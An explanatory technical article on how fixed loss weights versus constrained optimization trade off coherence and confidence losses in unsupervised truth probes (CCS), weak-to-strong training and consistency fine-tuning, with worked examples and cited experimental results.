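# Fixed Penalty Weights and Constrained Optimization for Balancing Coherence and Confidence Losses

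## What are coherence and confidence losses, and when do they conflict?

Coherence losses and confidence losses are quantities that training minimizes in language models or in the small classifiers researchers attach to them. A coherence loss is higher when a model's probabilities contradict one another, and a confidence loss is higher when they are near the middle of their range. Neither requires correct answers to compute, so both are useful where nobody knows the answers or where human answers would mislead. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, argued that a model trained to imitate people can copy their mistakes, and that a model trained to please human raters may produce errors the raters cannot detect. Their method combines the two losses because a useless solution can minimize either one alone. Whether the two losses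 then conflict depends on what the model knows and how flexible the classifier is.

### Credences, incoherence and hedging

A contrast pair is a statement and its negation, put to a model in separate queries. For example, the pair could be "The library is open on Sundays" and "The library is not open on Sundays". The model assigns a credence, the probability that a statement is true, to each: p for the statement and q for its negation. Exactly one of the two is true, so the rules of probability require p + q = 1. The incoherence of the pair is how far p + q is from 1, v = |p + q − 1|. A model that gives 0.8 and 0.4 has v = 0.2.

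The gap can be expressed as a bettor's guaranteed profit. If each credence is the price the model will pay for a ticket worth 1 when the statement is true, a bettor who sells the model both tickets collects 1.2, pays out 1 whatever the library's hours are, and keeps 0.2. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that credences are coherent exactly when no Dutch book against them exists. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses this theorem to test 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 14 overlapping events about a stock's return on the next trading day. The test doesn't require knowing what the stock later did. A guaranteed profit was possible against every model, and the average profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. For a single contrast pair, profit per unit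 staked equals v/2.

Coherence is a weaker property than accuracy. A model that assigns probability 1 to "open" and 0 to "not open" is coherent even if the library is closed on Saturday night. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster is perfectly coherent but forecasts poorly.

Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 are also coherent, but they give no information about the library. Hedging means giving middling credences that pass coherence checks but carry little information. Entropy measures the uncertainty in a credence. For a yes/no credence p, it is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit at 0.5, about 0.88 bits at 0.7, 0.47 bits at 0.9 and 0 at 0 or 1. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, defines an informativeness score, 1 − H(p)/H(0.5),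 which is 0 for a credence of 0.5 and 1 for certainty. In the preprint's measurements, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had almost no incoherence within any one question format, but its informativeness was close to 1 almost everywhere. Dragonevskiy concluded that part of the apparent gain in coherence with model size was only a gain in certainty.

### The two losses of Contrast-Consistent Search

The method of Burns and colleagues, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), does not retrain the language model. It trains a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. For each yes/no question the researchers write one version that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No", and record the activations for both. From each group they subtract the group's average, which removes the trace of the words "Yes" and "No" themselves. A single linear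 layer and a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, then turn the two sets of activations into p and q. Training minimizes the average, over all questions, of

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The left-hand term, v squared, is the coherence loss, which Burns and colleagues call the consistency loss. The right-hand term is the confidence loss.

Neither loss works alone, because an uninformative probe can minimize either one. A probe that hedges on every question with p = q = 0.5 has a coherence loss of 0. The confidence loss is usually included to penalize this solution, where it equals 0.25, and *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) describes its purpose the same way. But the confidence loss is 0 at p = q = 0, where the probe rejects both "open" and "not open" and the coherence loss reaches its maximum of 1.

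The min(p, q)² formula also doesn't always match the general notion of confidence. The pair 0.5 and 0 gets the best possible score, 0, although a credence of 0.5 has a full bit of entropy. The pair 1 and 1 gets the worst possible score, although both credences are extreme. Later work often uses a symmetric version, the square of the smallest of p, q, 1 − p and 1 − q, which gives 1/1 and 0/0 the same score.

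At p = 1 and q = 0 both losses are zero, and the same holds at p = 0 and q = 1. A probe that can tell a statement from its negation therefore faces no trade-off at all. It can lower both losses together by moving the two credences apart. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, show this agreement in a line of algebra. Let X and Y be the readings of the statement and the negation along some direction in the activations, before the sigmoid. After the subtraction of averages, the variance of their difference is

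Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

The sum E(X²) + E(Y²) measures confidence, since it grows as readings move away from zero. The remainder, −2E(XY), measures coherence, since it is positive when the two readings tend to have opposite signs. A direction that pushes statements and negations far apart serves both aims. It need not be the direction of truth, because Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes/no feature of the questions can bring the CCS loss to zero.

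Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five of the models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. These averages exclude the sixth model because it had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, later removed each loss in turn on five datasets where CCS works well. Accuracy was 87% to 100% with both losses, 81% to 100% with the confidence loss alone, and only 60% to 70% with the coherence loss alone. The confidence loss seems to do more than prevent the 0.5/0.5 answer. A linear probe gives that answer when its weights shrink to zero or when they point in a direction along which the activations do not vary. Schouten and Bloem prevented both, and the coherence loss alone still reached only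 58% to 74%.

Their explanation is that a direction along which activations barely vary gives every statement a credence close to 0.5, so p + q is automatically close to 1. The confidence loss steers the probe toward directions with a wide spread, where coherence is less likely to arise by accident. However, the direction with the widest spread may belong to some feature other than the one the researcher wants. It is a little surprising that the confidence loss did so well alone, since setting both p and q to 0 also minimizes it. A likely reason is that these probes had no intercept and worked on activations with an average of zero, so they could not push every credence toward 0 at once.

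### Where the conflict comes from

In principle, both losses can always be zero at once, so they conflict only when something keeps the probe from reaching that point. The simplest obstacle is that the model has no information about the library, or has it but does not use it while processing the question. Burns and colleagues list both as limits of CCS, which requires that the model can evaluate the truth of the input and actually does so. In either case, the "Yes" and "No" versions differ only in the final word, and subtracting the averages has removed that difference. The probe receives the same input twice, so p must equal q. The only coherent answer is then 0.5 for both, and any increase in confidence makes the pair incoherent.

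A conflict can also arise on questions that the model does represent, because one small probe has to serve them all. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) works out what a linear probe must achieve. The probe's weights define a flat boundary (a hyperplane) through the space of activations, and the two members of every pair must lie on opposite sides of it at equal distances. Only the overall size of the weights affects how confident the probe is.

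In a made-up example, a probe's readings are +1 and −1 for the library pair, and −0.2 and −1 for a similar question about a museum. The library credences are 0.73 and 0.27, which are coherent. The museum credences are 0.45 and 0.27, with v = 0.28. Tripling the weights improves confidence on both questions. The library credences become 0.95 and 0.05 and stay coherent, but the museum credences become 0.35 and 0.05, which are less coherent, with v = 0.60.

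Another direction might suit the museum better and the library worse. With few questions and thousands of weights, a probe can usually find a direction that suits every training pair, so this conflict should grow with the number and variety of the questions. Schouten and Bloem's results are consistent with this, though accuracy measures the conflict only indirectly. They trained CCS probes on Llama-2-7b from 30 random starting points per dataset. On the answer word, accuracy was 99% or higher for three sets of simple factual statements, but 59% on COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, and 54% on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They attribute the unreliable cases to datasets whose pairs do not isolate a single feature.

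The remaining source of conflict is another training objective that pulls credences toward true labels or toward the model's earlier beliefs. A pull toward truth need not oppose coherence. Dragonevskiy, extending an older theorem, proves that moving incoherent credences to the nearest coherent ones lowers the Brier score, the squared distance between credences and truth, whatever the truth is. For example, if a model has credence 0.8 that the library is open and 0.4 that it is closed, the nearest coherent credences are 0.7 and 0.3. This change lowers the score from 0.20 to 0.18 if the library is open and from 1.00 to 0.98 if it is closed.

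But a loss that rewards accuracy does conflict with the confidence loss when the model is rightly unsure. If seven in ten libraries open on Sundays and the model can't tell which ones do, a credence of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21, which is better than the 0.30 for a credence of 1. A penalty for departing from earlier beliefs can conflict with both the coherence and confidence losses. If the model's earlier credences in a claim and its negation were 0.8 and 0.4, the penalty resists a move to the coherent pair 0.7 and 0.3 as well as a move to the confident pair 1 and 0.

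Training can also miss the good solution that the theorem guarantees. Dragonevskiy fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on known facts with a penalty for incoherence, using four random seeds. Two of the four runs collapsed, and probing found two forms of collapse: every credence at 0.5, or extreme credences that agreed with one another but were no longer related to the truth. The theorem allows this because it compares incoherent credences only with the nearest coherent ones, and training may settle on others. If a library is open, for example, moving from credences of 0.8 in "open" and 0.4 in "not open" to 0.5 in each also removes all incoherence, but it raises the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.50.

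In a follow-up, Dragonevskiy added an anchor (a Brier penalty on statements of known truth), and eight of ten runs kept their accuracy. The anchor may not fully explain this result, because the follow-up also used a weaker incoherence penalty and kept the best checkpoint of each run. However, four further runs at the original penalty strength also kept their accuracy. This kind of anchor requires labels.

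Building coherence into the classifier does not remove the need to balance losses. *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024) describes a probe whose final softmax layer forces its outputs to sum to one, so it needs no coherence loss. The method still needs a confidence loss, with an adjustable exponent, and an added term that rewards entropy.

### The trade-off in numbers

Return to the library, and suppose again that the activations hold no trace of the answer, so that p and q share one value. These are the outcomes open to the probe:

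| Shared credence (p = q) | Coherence loss | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Going down the table, the confidence loss falls and the coherence loss rises. The rows lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which neither loss can fall without the other rising. A shared credence of 0.6 is off the frontier because its coherence loss of 0.04 and confidence loss of 0.36 are both higher than the losses at 0.5. This frontier is convex, meaning that it bulges toward the corner where both losses are zero, but not every frontier is. The operating point is the point on the frontier that developers settle on for training and using the system.

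The plain sum in CCS already sets a tradeoff between the two losses. Adding the two columns gives 0.25 at a shared credence of 0.5, 0.20 at 0.4 and 0.25 at 0.3, and the exact minimum is at 0.4. So on a question about which the model knows nothing, the CCS objective is lower at 0.4/0.4, where v = 0.2, than at the honest 0.5/0.5. A real probe would not land exactly there, because its weights serve other questions too. Averages can also hide this compromise. If the probe answers nine questions in ten with 1 and 0, the tenth, at 0.4/0.4, adds only 0.02 to the average loss.

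Researchers choose an operating point in one of two ways. A weighted sum minimizes the coherence loss plus w times the confidence loss, with the weight w fixed before training. Constrained optimization minimizes one loss while keeping the other at or below a set threshold. For the library, either a weight of 1 or a threshold of 0.04 on the coherence loss gives credences of 0.4 and 0.4. With the threshold, the developer directly sets how much incoherence to accept, here v of at most 0.2. With the weight, the developer learns v only after the minimization.

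## What does a fixed weight decide, and why must it be retuned?

A fixed weight sets an exchange rate between two losses. When a developer minimizes the coherence loss plus w times the confidence loss, each fall of 1 in the confidence loss offsets a rise of up to w in the coherence loss, and training settles where no further exchange at that rate lowers the total. The incoherence of the finished probe or model also depends on what the model knows about the questions, the formula for each loss and whatever else the objective contains. If any of these changes, the same weight gives a different trade-off.

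### From a weight to an amount of incoherence

Suppose again that the model's activations hold no trace of whether the library opens on Sundays, so that p and q share one value, r. With the CCS losses and a weight w on the confidence loss, the objective is

(1 − 2r)² + w r²

Its derivative with respect to r is −4(1 − 2r) + 2wr. Setting this to zero gives the credence at which training settles, and the incoherence follows from it:

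r = 2/(4 + w)

v = 1 − 2r = w/(4 + w)

| Weight w | Shared credence r | Incoherence v |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.71 |

The tradeoff between the two losses depends on r. Lowering r from 0.40 to 0.39 raises the coherence loss by 0.0084 and lowers the confidence loss by 0.0079, so at a weight of 1 it increases the total loss. Lowering r from 0.50 to 0.49 raises the coherence loss by only 0.0004 and lowers the confidence loss by 0.0099. Because a squared loss hardly penalizes small violations, every positive weight, however small, moves the credences away from the honest 0.5 and 0.5.

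The row for w = 4 also shows what happens when a developer changes the units of a loss. Suppose the developer doubles min(p, q) before squaring it, so that the confidence loss for hedging is 1 instead of 0.25. The loss is now four times as large everywhere. It still rewards the same behavior, but with the weight left at 1, v rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The units of entropy matter in the same way. Entropy in nats, which use the natural logarithm, is 0.69 times entropy in bits, so a weight of 1 on entropy in bits equals a weight of 1.44 on entropy in nats.

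Changing the shape of a loss is harder to undo than changing its scale, because no single factor converts weights for the old loss into weights for the new one. Dutch-book penalties, for example, use the bettor's guaranteed profit, v/2, in place of v². If the objective for the library is v/2 + w r², the credences stay at exactly 0.5 for every weight up to 1, and above that v = 1 − 1/w. At a weight of 1, v is therefore 0 instead of the 0.2 that the squared loss gives, and at a weight of 4 it is 0.75 instead of 0.5.

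### The same weight on a different mix of questions

The formula v = w/(4 + w) applies to a single question on which the model provides no signal. A real dataset mixes such questions with others that have signal. Let s be the share of questions without signal, and suppose the probe outputs 1 and 0 on all the others, with zero loss. The mean incoherence is then s × w/(4 + w). At a weight of 1, it is 0.2 if every question lacks signal and 0.1 if only half do.

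A developer who is willing to accept a mean v of 0.1 would need a different weight for each dataset:

| Share of questions without signal | Mean v at w = 1 | Weight that gives a mean v of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 4 |

If the model has no information on 10% of the questions, no finite weight gives a mean v of 0.1, because v on a single question cannot exceed 1. Finding the right weight from this table requires knowing that share, which developers usually don't, since they use label-free probes to find out what a model knows.

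The calculation treats each question separately, which is a simplification because one linear probe serves them all, but its main point doesn't depend on this. A fixed weight sets the rate at which coherence loss can be traded for confidence loss on each question, and the average outcome depends on how many questions allow such a trade.

### Midpoint-Displacement: a weight chosen with labels

CCS adds its two losses one to one. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* tests a loss in which the balance is adjustable. Let X and Y again be the readings of a contrast pair before the sigmoid, with the probe's weight vector held at length 1. The Midpoint-Displacement loss is

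λ × average of (X + Y)² − (1 − λ) × average of (X − Y)²

The first average measures incoherence, since X + Y is zero when the readings are equal and opposite, and the second measures confidence. At λ = 0, the loss depends only on confidence and behaves much like principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest spread. As λ approaches 1, the loss depends almost entirely on coherence.

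The researchers first looked for the λ that best imitates CCS. For each of 20 combinations of model and dataset, they chose the λ whose direction was closest to the directions that CCS probes find. This λ was always between 0.90 and 0.99, so in the units of this loss, the one-to-one sum of CCS behaves like a weighting between 9 to 1 and about 110 to 1 in favor of coherence. The match is only approximate, since the cosine similarity between the two kinds of probe (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) averaged 0.63, compared with 0.78 between CCS probes trained from different starting points.

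They then used labels to choose λ for accuracy. For each combination, they tried eleven values from 0 to 0.99 and trained three probes at each. They kept the value with the best training accuracy and searched again around it. The table gives test accuracy averaged over five datasets. UnifiedQA appears twice because it has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output.

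| Activations | CCS | PCA | Midpoint-Displacement, λ chosen with labels | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA encoder | 0.686 | 0.738 | 0.741 | 0.884 |
| UnifiedQA decoder | 0.831 | 0.753 | 0.818 | 0.914 |
| DeBERTa | 0.774 | 0.861 | 0.874 | 0.914 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.551 | 0.574 | 0.590 | 0.758 |
| Average | 0.711 | 0.731 | 0.756 | 0.867 |

The new loss beats CCS by 4.5 points on average, but the difference ranges from a gain of ten points on DeBERTa to a drop of about one point on the UnifiedQA decoder. The comparison also favors the new loss because its weight was chosen using labels, while CCS was trained without them. PCA, which has no weight to choose, achieved nearly half of the average gain without labels.

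The best λ can differ even within one dataset. These are the results for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages:

| Activations | λ chosen with labels | Accuracy at that λ | Accuracy of CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA encoder | 0.00 | 0.783 | 0.523 |
| UnifiedQA decoder | 0.79 | 0.963 | 0.978 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.810 | 0.660 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.99 | 0.534 | 0.508 |

Not all of this variation is meaningful. On GPT-Neo the probe is close to guessing at any weight, so the chosen value is probably noise. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, accuracy with the UnifiedQA encoder was 0.920 at λ = 0 and 0.923 at λ = 0.99, so the weight hardly mattered. But on BoolQ with the same encoder, accuracy was 0.783 at λ = 0 and 0.517 at λ = 0.98, so the weight determined whether the probe worked, and detecting this required labels.

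The researchers list the need for labels as a limitation. They suggest computing λ from statistics of the data, finding a value that transfers between datasets, or using a small number of labeled examples. The BoolQ results are evidence against a transferable value, at least across models.

### The confidence weight in weak-to-strong training

Another confidence loss whose weight is often reused comes from weak-to-strong training, where a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. The setup imitates a future in which people supervise systems that know more than they do. The confidence loss competes with a loss for disagreeing with the weak labels rather than with a coherence loss, but its weight plays the same role as before.

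For one yes/no question, let f be the strong model's credence, f_w the weak model's credence, and f̂ the strong model's credence rounded to 0 or 1. The objective is

(1 − α) × CE(f, f_w) + α × CE(f, f̂)

where CE is cross-entropy, a loss that is smallest when f equals its target. The sum equals a single cross-entropy with a mixed target, (1 − α) f_w + α f̂.

Suppose the weak model gives a claim a credence of 0.3 and the strong model gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. At α = 0.2 the mixed target is 0.44, so training pulls the strong model toward the weak model's answer, "no". At α = 0.5 the target is 0.65, and at α = 0.75 it is 0.825, so the strong model keeps its "yes". The answer changes at about α = 0.29. If the weak model's credence were 0, α would have to exceed 0.5 for the strong model to keep its answer.

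The 2023 experiments that introduced this loss used students from the GPT-4 family. The maximum α was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. α rose linearly from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training, so the student learned something from the weak labels before its own answers began to count. The experimenters also moved the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch rounded up to 1, which assumes that half of the answers are "yes". This balancing had little effect for most models and datasets but helped significantly in a few settings.

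The benefit of the confidence loss depended on the size gap between the supervisor and the student. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median share of the performance gap that the student recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% across 22 language tasks. With small students, it did slightly worse than plain training on the weak labels. The experimenters had tuned their settings on smaller models and eight of the datasets, but they still used a larger α for the largest students.

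Later papers used different values. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes α as a fixed weight that is usually 0.5. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) used 0.2 in experiments with GPT-2 models on pairs of harmless and harmful replies, because the confidence term was unstable at a batch size of 16 and a low weight kept it from dominating. The improvement was slight, which may be due to the lower weight or the smaller models, since no experiment varied one without the other.

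*Vision Superalignment* (2024) replaces the fixed weight in its loss for image models with one computed for each image from confidence levels, so the student relies on its own prediction for some images and on the weak model's label for others. This addresses the problem of mixed questions because one weight no longer has to suit every example. However, researchers still have to choose the function that sets the weight, and the loss would favor the student's prediction even when the student is confidently wrong.

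### Weight sweeps in consistency training

Several recent papers on consistency training report how results change with the weight. Most use "consistency" to mean agreement between a model's outputs on different versions of one input, which is a looser requirement than the probability rules, but the same questions about the weight apply.

*CDLM* (2025) is the clearest case of a weight that only corrects for differences in scale between losses. It trains diffusion language models, which write text by filling in masked positions over several steps, to produce good answers in fewer steps. Its objective adds three losses: imitation of a teacher model, the model's agreement with itself, and the ordinary loss for predicting masked words in real text. The ordinary loss has a weight of 0.01 for one model, Dream, and 0.1 for another, LLaDA, because its absolute scale is smaller on LLaDA. Training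 on self-agreement without the teacher collapsed.

Removing the ordinary loss raised scores on a coding test and lowered them on a mathematics test, so the best weight also depends on which skill the developer cares about.

*MoMaTune* (2026) tested different weights on a loss for consistency between differently ordered versions of a record, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on numerical records. The weight on the main loss stayed at 0.5. On a protein dataset, R² (the share of variation that the model's representations explain) rose from 0.396 without the consistency loss to 0.420 at a weight of 1, then fell to 0.414 at a weight of 4. On the other dataset, the weight made no difference. The tests used one random seed, so the gap between 0.420 and 0.414 may be due to chance.

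*Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026) tests more values. It trains a model that handles images and text to reason consistently across different views of a problem, using consistency weights of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. On ten mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, the best weight was 0.5 on five, 0.3 on two, 0.1 on one and 0 on two. The average score rose from 50.8 at a weight of 0 to 52.3 at 0.5, but more than half of that gain comes from one benchmark, where the score rose from 30 to 40. Scores on that benchmark move in steps of 3.33 points, which suggests it has only 30 questions, so the ten-point rise would be three more correct answers. Training on consistency alone scored lower than training without it on seven of the ten benchmarks.

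In these sweeps, results change fairly little near the best weight, so a weight that is wrong by a factor of two may make little difference. But the best weight differs between benchmarks for one trained system, and sometimes it is zero.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) train for coherence in the strict sense. They fine-tune a smaller language model to revise probability forecasts by GPT-5.1. Each forecast belongs to a group of logically related questions, such as whether a candidate wins by at least 1% and whether they win by at least 5%. The objective combines the Brier score on questions whose outcomes are known (weight 0.33), the squared distance from the original forecasts (0.34), and a consistency loss (0.33).

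The consistency loss has its own weights. It combines squared errors for forecasts that should sum to 1 with a linear penalty for forecasts in the wrong order, such as a higher probability for the 5% win than for the 1% win. The weights are 1 for a question and its complement, 1 for larger sets of exclusive outcomes, and 5 for ordering. A plausible reason for the 5 is that the squared and linear penalties are in different units. In the original forecasts, the average squared error for sets of exclusive outcomes was 0.224, while the average ordering error was 0.019, about a twelfth as large.

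Yuan and colleagues then removed the consistency loss and moved its weight to the Brier score. The Brier score improved on the original forecasts by 9.7% without the consistency loss and by 9.3% with it, a difference well within chance. Coherence improved much more with the consistency loss. Violations of the sum-to-one rules fell by 52% without it and by 86% with it, and ordering errors fell by 37% and 83%. At a weight of about a third, the extra coherence came with no detectable loss of accuracy. The ablations compare only these two settings, so they do not show how far the weight could rise before accuracy suffered. The method also relies on known outcomes to keep the forecasts accurate while the consistency loss makes them more coherent.

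### One penalty weight, with and without an anchor

The training runs in Dragonevskiy's Dutch-book preprint show what can happen without that hold. The objective adds λ times a penalty to an ordinary loss on facts with known answers. The penalty is the bettor's guaranteed profit, which is v/2 for a statement and its negation. When the model gets one statement in two formats, a Russian yes/no question and an English true/false question, the profit is half the difference between the two credences. Dragonevskiy wrote down pass marks before each experiment, but no outside registry holds them.

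Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 1,000 steps with λ = 1 in the four runs without an anchor, two of which collapsed. Dragonevskiy also trained a control group on the facts alone. The evaluation included chain questions, which require the model to combine several comparisons, such as working out who is oldest.

| | Before training | Facts only | Facts plus penalty, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
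| Profit on negations (median) | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 |
| Profit across formats (mean) | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.043 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 0.553 | 0.862 | 0.789 |
| Accuracy on chain questions | 0.720 | 0.950 | 0.704 |

Training on facts alone made the model more accurate but less coherent about negations. The penalty removed nearly all of the incoherence but lowered accuracy on average. The effect on accuracy differed by seed. One run matched the control, with 0.855 on facts and 0.975 on chains, while chain accuracy in the two collapsed runs fell to chance.

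The successful run had a negation profit of 0.006, twice the average of the four runs, so a developer who looked only at incoherence would have had no reason to prefer it. The successful and unsuccessful runs also used the same weight and differed only in random seed.

The anchor in the follow-up had a weight of 0.5. It left out statements about invented people and places, because a credence near 0.5 is the honest answer there. To pick the best checkpoint, Dragonevskiy scored the model every 200 steps with another fixed weighted sum, which gave equal weight to the error rate on held-out facts and each of the two profits.

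A later experiment ran the anchor without the profit penalty. Together, the anchored runs amount to a small sweep of λ:

| λ, with an anchor weight of 0.5 | Profit on negations (median) | Profit across formats (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| 0.3 | 0.0015 | 0.041 |
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.058 |

Almost all of the improvement came from raising the weight from 0 to 0.3. Accuracy on facts was 0.848 at a weight of 0.3 and 0.850 at 1, against 0.832 for the control. The higher weight did somewhat worse across formats, but the difference is not much larger than the usual variation between runs. With known truths in the objective, a threefold change in the weight mattered little at this model size.

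### The same weights on a larger model

Dragonevskiy next applied the same objective and weights, λ = 0.3 and an anchor of 0.5, to Qwen2.5-7B, a model with more than four times as many parameters. The penalty still reduced profit, from 0.118 in the control group to 0.000 on negations and from 0.059 to 0.030 across formats. The reduction across formats fell just short of the halving that Dragonevskiy had set as the pass mark. But one of the four runs collapsed, with an accuracy of 0.513 on facts, and another narrowly missed the mark for stability. The other two were healthy, with 0.789 and 0.829 on facts and almost perfect scores on chains.

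Training on facts alone also went badly at this size. In two of the four control runs, the untrained model had the best combined score, because fine-tuning damaged coherence faster than it improved accuracy. The collapse may therefore have causes other than the penalty weight, such as the learning rate, which also came from the smaller model.

Another experiment kept the 1.5-billion-parameter model but replaced the exact formula for profit with a small neural network, which learned to find profitable bets among four genuine ones and four decoys that could never pay out. By the end, the network placed 75% of its stakes on the genuine bets. The language model trained against it reached a profit of 0.000 on negations and 0.041 across formats, and an accuracy of 0.836 on facts, close to the results with the exact formula. Accuracy on chains was lower and more variable, averaging 0.735. With a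 learned opponent, the weight multiplies a different penalty, whose size changes during training as the opponent improves.

To test whether the weights caused the failure at 7 billion parameters, Dragonevskiy lowered λ to 0.15 in two runs and raised the anchor weight to 0.8 in two others. The first change cut the ratio of λ to the anchor weight from 0.6 to 0.3, and the second cut it to about 0.38. The failure did not recur in any of the four runs, which scored 0.76 to 0.80 on facts and at least 0.98 on chains. Dragonevskiy concludes that the weights need retuning at each model size and that a small search can find a stable setting.

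The evidence for that conclusion is thin, and the preprint calls the search exploratory. If one run in four collapses at the original weights, four healthy runs in a row would happen by luck about 32% of the time. The search also depended on labels, because Dragonevskiy identified healthy runs by their accuracy on facts and chains. The coherence test had not detected the collapses at the smaller size.

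## When can no fixed weight reach the wanted trade-off?

Retuning helps only if some weight produces the trade-off a developer wants. On some frontiers, every weight gives one extreme or the other, so even a very fine search won't find a weight that produces an outcome in between. Whether this happens depends on the shape of the frontier, which depends on how the losses measure incoherence and confidence and on what the model can do.

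### Why some outcomes never win

Suppose a developer can choose among three trained probes, and the total is again the coherence loss plus w times the confidence loss.

| Probe | Coherence loss | Confidence loss | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.8 | Total at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.200 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

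All three probes are on the Pareto frontier, since none is better than another on both losses. But B doesn't have the lowest total at any positive weight w. A and C have an average coherence loss of 0.10, the same as B's, and an average confidence loss of 0.125, which is 0.025 lower than B's. B's total is therefore 0.025w higher than the average of A's and C's totals. At least one of those two totals is no higher than their average, so it is lower than B's.

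The same argument works for any set of outcomes. Each outcome is a point (x, y), where x is the coherence loss and y is the confidence loss. Points with the same weighted sum c lie on the line x + w y = c, and lowering c moves this line toward the origin. Minimizing the weighted sum means finding the line closest to the origin that still touches an attainable point.

If a point P lies above the straight segment between two attainable points, some point M on the segment has the same coherence loss as P and a lower confidence loss. M's total is therefore lower than P's for any positive weight. Because the total is linear in the two losses, M's total is a weighted average of the totals at the two ends of the segment. At least one end must then also have a lower total than P, so no positive weight can make P the minimum.

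The convex hull of a set is the set of all weighted averages of its points. Minimizing a weighted sum can find only attainable points on the edge of the hull that faces the ideal corner. A constraint threshold can also reach attainable points off that edge. If the developer caps the coherence loss at 0.10, the cap rules out probe C, and B has the lower confidence loss of the two remaining probes.

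Weighted sums reach every part of a Pareto curve only when the curve is convex. This limitation was already well known when *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) gave a geometrical argument for it. The paper also explains that even on a convex curve, evenly spaced weights usually give unevenly spaced outcomes, because the weight corresponds to the slope of the curve.

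The CCS losses show the effect on a question without signal. If a is the confidence loss's share of the total weight, then w = a/(1 − a) and the solution from the last section becomes v = a/(4 − 3a). Shares of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give v of 0, 0.08, 0.20, 0.43 and 1, so more than half of the range of incoherence lies between shares of 0.75 and 1.

### Measuring uncertainty with entropy

Take the library question without signal again, with r as the shared credence. Let the coherence loss be v itself, not its square, and let the confidence loss be the entropy h of the shared credence, in bits. For r between 0 and 0.5, v = 1 − 2r, so r = (1 − v)/2 and the frontier is

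entropy = h((1 − v)/2)

| Shared credence | v | Entropy | Total at w = 0.9 | Total at w = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.99 | 1.19 |
| 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.971 | 1.07 | 1.27 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.811 | 1.23 | 1.39 |
| 0.00 | 1 | 0.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every weight w below 1 puts the lowest total at complete hedging, and every weight above 1 puts it at confident contradiction, where the probe rejects both "open" and "not open". At exactly 1 the two ends tie. No weight puts the lowest total between them, because the entropy curve lies above the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), so the total there is greater than v + w(1 − v). That expression is a weighted average of w, the total for hedging, and 1, the total for contradiction, so it can't be lower than both.

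A developer who wants v = 0.2 cannot get it by choosing a weight. Moving the shared credence from 0.5 to 0.4 adds 0.2 to incoherence and lowers entropy by only 0.029 bits. The last steps toward 0 lower entropy much more for the same added incoherence. So with any weight, if moving partway from 0.5 lowers the total loss, moving all the way to 0 lowers it more.

Gradient descent has a further difficulty, because it finds a nearby minimum, which may not be the lowest one. On this curve both ends are local minima at every positive weight, with a peak between them where

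(1 + v)/(1 − v) = 2^(2/w)

The peak is at v = 0.88 for a weight of 0.5, at 0.60 for a weight of 1 and at 0.33 for a weight of 2. Training returns to hedging if it starts below the peak and moves to contradiction if it starts above it. A probe that starts with both outputs at 0.4 returns to 0.5 for both at any weight below about 3.4, even though contradiction has a lower total loss than hedging at every weight above 1.

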